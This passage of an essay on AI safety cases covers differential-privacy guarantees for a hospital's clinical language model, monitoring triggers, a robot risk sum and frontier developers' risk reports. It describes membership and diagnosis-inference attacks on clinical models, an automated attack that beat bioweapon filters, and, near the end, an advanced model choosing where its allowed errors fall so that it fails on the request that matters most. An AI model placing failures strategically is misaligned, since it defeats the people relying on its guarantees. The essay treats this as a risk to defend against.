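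The officer begins with a limit that patients can discuss. A patient's notes may at most triple the odds anyone assigns to that patient having a particular diagnosis. For this limit, the odds formula gives ε = ln 3, about 1.1, if the guarantee compares datasets in which one patient's notes replace another's. The officer sets δ at 10⁻⁸. Kazan and colleagues proved a conversion that then limits the growth in the odds to a factor of 3.04, except with a probability of one in a million for each patient.

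The claim at the top of the safety case is that outside doctors can use the model without exposing patients' diagnoses to an intolerable degree. It depends on six others:

| Claim | Evidence | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The training method satisfies ε = ln 3 and δ = 10⁻⁸ | A proof that a second expert has checked, and a second program's calculation of ε | The company tried out settings on real notes and left those runs out of ε |
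| The program follows the method | Code review, quick tests and an audit with invented patients | The program limits the influence of each note, not of each patient |
| The privacy unit covers all of a patient's notes | A search for duplicate registrations and for patients named in other people's notes | A patient has two record numbers |
| The notes can at most triple anyone's odds of a diagnosis | The odds formula, and a list of everything else the hospital has released | Another release from the same notes |
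| Tripling the odds is tolerable | A decision by a panel that includes patients | Someone close to a patient already has a strong suspicion |
| Use stays within these conditions | Access controls, logs and a register of releases | Someone connects the model to live patient records |

The officer turned down the readmission model partly because of the fourth row. If the hospital had published that model at ε = 8, the total ε for both models would be about 9.1, and a patient's odds could grow almost 9,000-fold.

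### The program and the privacy unit

To protect patients rather than individual notes, DP-SGD has to combine the changes from all of a patient's notes and shrink the result to at most C before adding noise. A programmer might easily shrink the change from each note separately instead. A patient with 14 notes could then shift the sum by up to 14C, but the noise was only meant to hide a shift of up to C.

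An audit could catch such a mistake. At ε = ln 3, an auditor with a perfect attack would need only about 11 models trained with a patient's record and 11 without, compared with about 9,000 of each at ε = 8. Real attacks are imperfect and require more models, but for a small model the company could probably afford the extra training.

The privacy unit matters even more for notes than for web text. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, trained a language model on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of American family practices, an average of about 14 notes and 37,000 tokens per patient. An average patient's notes would fill about 72 sequences of 512 tokens. If the company protected each sequence at ε = 1.1, adding the ε values for that patient's sequences would give a total of about 80.

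Published work on private language models often protects units that would not suit the hospital. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) protects a single prompt. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* protects a single document in its experiments, to imitate settings where each document belongs to a different person. Only 3.9% of the patients in Ronaghi and colleagues' data had a single visit. Doctors also copy text from one note into the next. Of the revealing passages that the model had memorized and that belonged to only one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes.

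Even a guarantee for each patient may not cover all the text about that patient. If the hospital has registered someone twice, the total ε for that person is 2.2 and the odds can grow ninefold. A baby's notes may also record that the mother has HIV. The company can merge duplicate registrations before training and treat the notes of a mother and her newborn as one unit, but it will not find every such link.

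### A figure that a test can refute

Ronaghi and colleagues also show the risk to the hospital of ordinary training. They gave their model different amounts of information about a patient, had it write a clinical note, and checked whether the note revealed any of six sensitive diagnoses. Their score is how often a patient with the diagnosis ranked above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

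An attacker who knew only public facts, such as age and occupation, averaged 0.53. The average rose to 0.74 for an attacker who knew the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the last visit, the doctor and the practice. Those details are in an ordinary appointment reminder. An attacker who had them scored 0.82 for HIV and 0.91 for abortion.

To find out how much of this came from training, Ronaghi and colleagues compared patients whose notes were in the training data with patients whose notes were not. For each diagnosis, they assembled four groups of 100 people, one for each combination of having the diagnosis or not and being in the training data or not, and matched the groups by age, sex and number of notes. For HIV, the score was 0.32 higher for patients in the training data, so for the others the attack did no better than guessing.

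When the model indicated that a patient had had an abortion, it was right 98% of the time. About half of the test patients had had one, so the model's indication raised the odds by a factor of about 48, compared with the hospital's limit of 3. Part of that increase comes from what anyone could infer from the appointment details. Of all patients in the training data, 7.8% had had an abortion, and at that rate the same factor would make the model right about 80% of the time.

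The hospital can run this test on its own model and compare the score with the limit the theorem implies. At ε = ln 3, an attack's detection rate can be at most three times its false-alarm rate, and the share of HIV patients it misses must be at least a third of the share of other patients it correctly clears. If patients with and without HIV are otherwise alike, and ignoring δ, these limits keep the score at or below 0.75. With 100 patients in each group, chance would rarely push the measured score above 0.81. A higher score would suggest that the program, the privacy unit or the matching is wrong.

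The company has to leave some patients out of training to make this comparison. It also has to score every patient, whereas Ronaghi and colleagues counted only the generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis.

The officer should not require that the model never copy text. In Ronaghi and colleagues' study, 36% of the copied tokens came from templates, such as lists of symptoms that a patient doesn't have. Some copied passages appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. A private model may legitimately learn such phrases, because no single patient's notes make much difference to whether it learns them.

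### Whether tripling the odds is tolerable

The panel can make the limit concrete by asking how sure someone must be before acting on a suspicion. Suppose an employer would treat an applicant differently only if at least 50% sure that the applicant has HIV. If the model can at most triple the odds, the employer must already be at least 25% sure before using it to reach that threshold. At ε = 8, the bound would allow the model to move an employer from about 0.03% to 50%.

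The limit protects less well against people who know the patient. A violent partner who has seen an appointment reminder may already be 50% sure that the patient had an abortion, and the limit allows that to rise to 75%. Ronaghi and colleagues list household members among those who could see such details. A panel that considered only insurers might accept a limit that is too weak for this patient. The panel could ask for a smaller ε or let patients keep their notes out of the training data.

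The model may not be worth using at ε = 1.1. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025) cites drops in accuracy of 40% or more when researchers applied differential privacy to clinical text. It compares several ways to limit the loss. In one, the company trains a larger model privately, has it write artificial notes, and trains a small model on those notes alone. Training on the notes is post-processing, so the small model has the same ε as the larger one. If every method produces poor letters, the hospital should drop the project or find more patients' notes to train on. Raising ε to 4 would let the odds grow by a factor of 55, which the panel did not agree to.

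### How cryptographers justify a key length

Cryptographers have long chosen parameters, such as the length of a key, by estimating what an attack would cost. A longer key gives an attacker more keys to try. The Data Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in 1977, used a 56-bit key, so there were about 72 quadrillion possible keys. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that year that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that found a key in 56 hours.

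The US government chose a successor with keys of at least 128 bits. Trying every 128-bit key would take a billion of the 1998 machines more than 100 billion years. NIST also attaches dates to its guidance on key lengths, and expects users to phase out keys with 112 bits of strength after 2030. Anyone who thinks a key is too short can dispute the estimated search time or the date.

The hospital can't copy all of this. Cryptographers can add a huge safety margin and avoid arguing about how much harm is tolerable, because a longer key takes very little extra computation, but a smaller ε makes the model worse. On the other hand, the bound at ε = ln 3 covers future attacks, whereas a new attack can make an old key length inadequate. The hospital would still have to revise its ε if people's view of the harm changed, for example because a new law made it dangerous to have had an abortion.

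The published safety case can list the attackers the panel considered, what those attackers already know, how long a diagnosis stays sensitive and when the panel will review the limit of 1.1. Another hospital could then adopt or reject the panel's reasoning instead of just copying the number.

### What to settle before training

A model is hard to reject once the hospital has paid for it. So before training starts, the officer should fix ε, δ, the privacy unit, the number of trial runs, the tests the model must pass and the lowest accuracy that would make it worth using. The safety case should also name the person who can refuse to release the model. If the company misses a target, it can propose a new one, but the panel has to approve the change and the safety case has to record it.

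Software can enforce part of this. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes recording each piece of safety evidence in machine-readable form. Each entry lists the property, how it was measured, the result, the conditions, and a digital fingerprint of the exact model. The release software checks the entries against a policy written in advance and blocks the release if any requirement isn't met. This prevents anyone from mistakenly releasing a new model based on an audit of an earlier version.

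Zhao also changes a claim when the evidence no longer supports it. A dataset might pass a check for personal information, but a model trained on it could still have memorized some. Zhao's system replaces the claim "contains no personal information" with a measured score for how well the model resists attacks.

Rules for combining evidence need as much care as the evidence itself. In one of Zhao's examples, two classifiers vote. Under attack, one is right on 80% of inputs and the other on 60%. Zhao suggests 60% as a conservative figure for the pair. But both could be right on as few as 40% of inputs, and any disagreement between two voters is a tie. A similar rule for privacy would use the larger ε of two releases instead of adding the two values.

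### Monitoring and withdrawal

If the officer were 95% confident in each of the six claims and the claims were independent, confidence that all six are true would be about 74%. That is too low for a release that nobody can reverse. The officer could instead approve a one-year service on the hospital's computers, without letting anyone download the model. Doctors elsewhere could still use it, and the hospital could switch it off. The hospital would have to protect whatever those doctors type in.

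Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that a self-driving car must keep checking whether the conditions its developers assumed still hold, because visibility or a sensor can get worse. The hospital's conditions change too, and it can decide in advance how to respond:

| What the hospital watches | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Results of new audits | A lower bound on ε above 1.1 | Switch off the service |
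| Scores on the diagnosis test | Above 0.81 for any diagnosis | Switch off the service until someone finds the cause |
| Proposed releases from the same patients' data | Total ε would exceed 1.1 | Refuse the release |
| Prompts to the service | An account enters many names with birth dates and visit dates | Suspend the account and investigate |
| Connections to other software | Someone gives the model access to live records | Disconnect it and write a separate safety case |

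Switching off the service does not undo what people have already learned from it. Retraining also adds to the privacy loss. If the company finds a fault and trains a corrected model on the same notes at ε = 1.1, the total is at least 2.2, twice what the panel accepted. The company could instead train the first model at ε = 0.55 and reserve the other 0.55 for one correction. That would make the first model less accurate, and the reserve would help only if the fault had not already used it up.

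### A residual-risk sum for the warehouse robot

For a controller with a verified input region, engineers can estimate how much of the remaining risk a better proof would remove. The chance of failure on a demand is roughly the sum of three terms:

The estimated overall failure rate is the sum of three terms: the probability that the assumptions are wrong times the failure rate if they are, the share of demands outside the region times the failure rate there, and the failure rate that the proof allows inside the region.

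Suppose the warehouse robot's engineers have a 1% doubt about their assumptions, for example about the brakes, and expect the robot to fail on one demand in 1,000 if they are wrong. One demand in 1,000 falls outside the verified region, where the robot fails 1% of the time. The proof allows one failure per million demands inside it. The sum is

0.01 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.000001 = 0.000021,

or 21 failures per million demands. With 200 demands a day, that is about one failure every 238 days.

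A proof ten times as tight would only lower the total to 20.1 per million, or one failure every 249 days. Halving the doubt about the assumptions would lower it to 16 per million, or one every 312 days. The engineers should therefore test the brakes before they improve the proof.

The proof's allowance would account for most of the total if it were larger. If the proof allowed one failure in 1,000 demands, the total would be 1,020 per million, and a proof ten times as tight would reduce it to 120. The allowance would also dominate if the engineers had nearly eliminated the other doubts. With a doubt of 0.01% and one demand in a million outside the region, it would make up about 90% of a total of 1.1 per million. The hospital was in a similar position with the readmission model at ε = 8. An attacker could become almost certain without violating the theorem's bound, so reducing ε was the most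 useful improvement. At ε = 1.1, the officer can do more by looking for duplicate records than by reducing ε further.

The sum is an average over two situations. The robot fails about 11 times per million demands if the assumptions are right, and about once every five days if they are wrong. If they are wrong, engineers who record every failure to brake would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one within 15 days. Monitoring can therefore limit how long the robot runs on a false assumption, but someone may get hurt before the engineers find out.

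### What the largest AI developers rely on

As far as their published documents show, the companies that build the most advanced AI models do not base decisions about severe risks on parameterized guarantees. Google's VaultGemma has such a guarantee, but it covers privacy in a small model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considers sabotage by AI models, automated research and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Its evidence includes capability tests, attempts to detect dangerous goals, monitoring, and filters that Anthropic tests by paying people to get past them. It rates the risks in words, such as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about Claude Mythos Preview, also relies on testing and monitoring. Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected it to make clear that testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring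 system.

The verdicts have changed as evidence came in. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low instead of very low, because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident about one unreleased model in its August report because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability. A rating in words is easy to revise, but outsiders can't calculate how much the new evidence should have changed it.

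The August report also shows why a safety case needs evidence about the system actually running. It disclosed that 133 million exchanges with contractors took place over eleven months with the bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A theorem about those filters would not have made those exchanges any safer.

Outsiders sometimes check the reasoning, as when the evaluator METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research. METR saw passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions.

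Google DeepMind and OpenAI also rely on judgement. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data, and uses them mainly to decide which scenarios deserve attention. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments include an explicit decision on whether a risk is acceptable. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a company governance body must also approve a safety case before general release of a model with critical capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a highly capable model before deploying it. An internal group advises on this, and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework is still the foundation of its approach.

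None of these documents gives a number, like ln 3, that a reader could dispute. That avoids false precision, but a claim that relies on the word "sufficiently" is at least as hard to check as one that relies on an unexplained ε.

#### A proof about which model is answering

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap describes a prototype that is closer to a guarantee. It checks whether outputs come from a specific set of model weights. Anthropic first called the project "provable inference" but renamed it "inference verification" in October 2026, because the old name suggested a narrower approach than the company thinks necessary. Such a check could support the claim that the model in use is the one the company tested, but it would not show that the model is safe.

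In the same roadmap, Anthropic says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", and its own results illustrate why. An automated system attacked three generations of the company's bioweapon filters, using eight questions that people had already tried in paid contests. It beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations of filter and question, and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the contests had lasted weeks or months. The best argument for wanting a proof is that evidence from failed attacks can become outdated this quickly.

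#### The UK AI Security Institute on formal methods

In *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) noted that most leading developers did not use proof-based approaches and that it was unclear whether these could scale to the most advanced models. It expected safety cases to combine mathematical arguments with experiments, failed attempts to break the safeguards, and evidence about the company and the setting.

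The institute's Alignment Team took a clearer position in May 2025, when it chose to work on asymptotic guarantees. These are proofs that a training process will produce a system with a stated property if it gets enough data, time and computing power. The team worried that experiments on current models may be too weak, but also that full formal verification "may be too hard to realistically achieve". The Alignment Project, the institute's fund of more than £15 million, also says that high assurance will require formal guarantees as well as observations. One of its advisers, the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln, argues on UK AISI's website that provable guarantees suit problems where a solution must withstand optimization pressure.

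The team's main example is debate, a method that trains AI systems in a game in which honest answers are supposed to win. Its safety case has four claims: training taught the systems to play well, the game rewards correct answers, behaviour stays similar after deployment, and being right most of the time is safe enough. As in the hospital's case, a theorem could support only part of this. The team also said it was far from having the theorem, because in some debates an honest system may need vastly more computation than a dishonest one.

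The last of the four claims would be hard to support even with a theorem. Such a guarantee would usually allow a small rate of errors, and standard theory treats those errors as random. UK AISI points out that a sufficiently advanced model might choose where its errors fall. If the permitted rate were one in a million, a model that handled a million requests could answer all but one correctly and fail on the request that mattered most. The robot's residual-risk sum would not apply to such a model, because it assumes that failures are no more likely when they would do the most harm.
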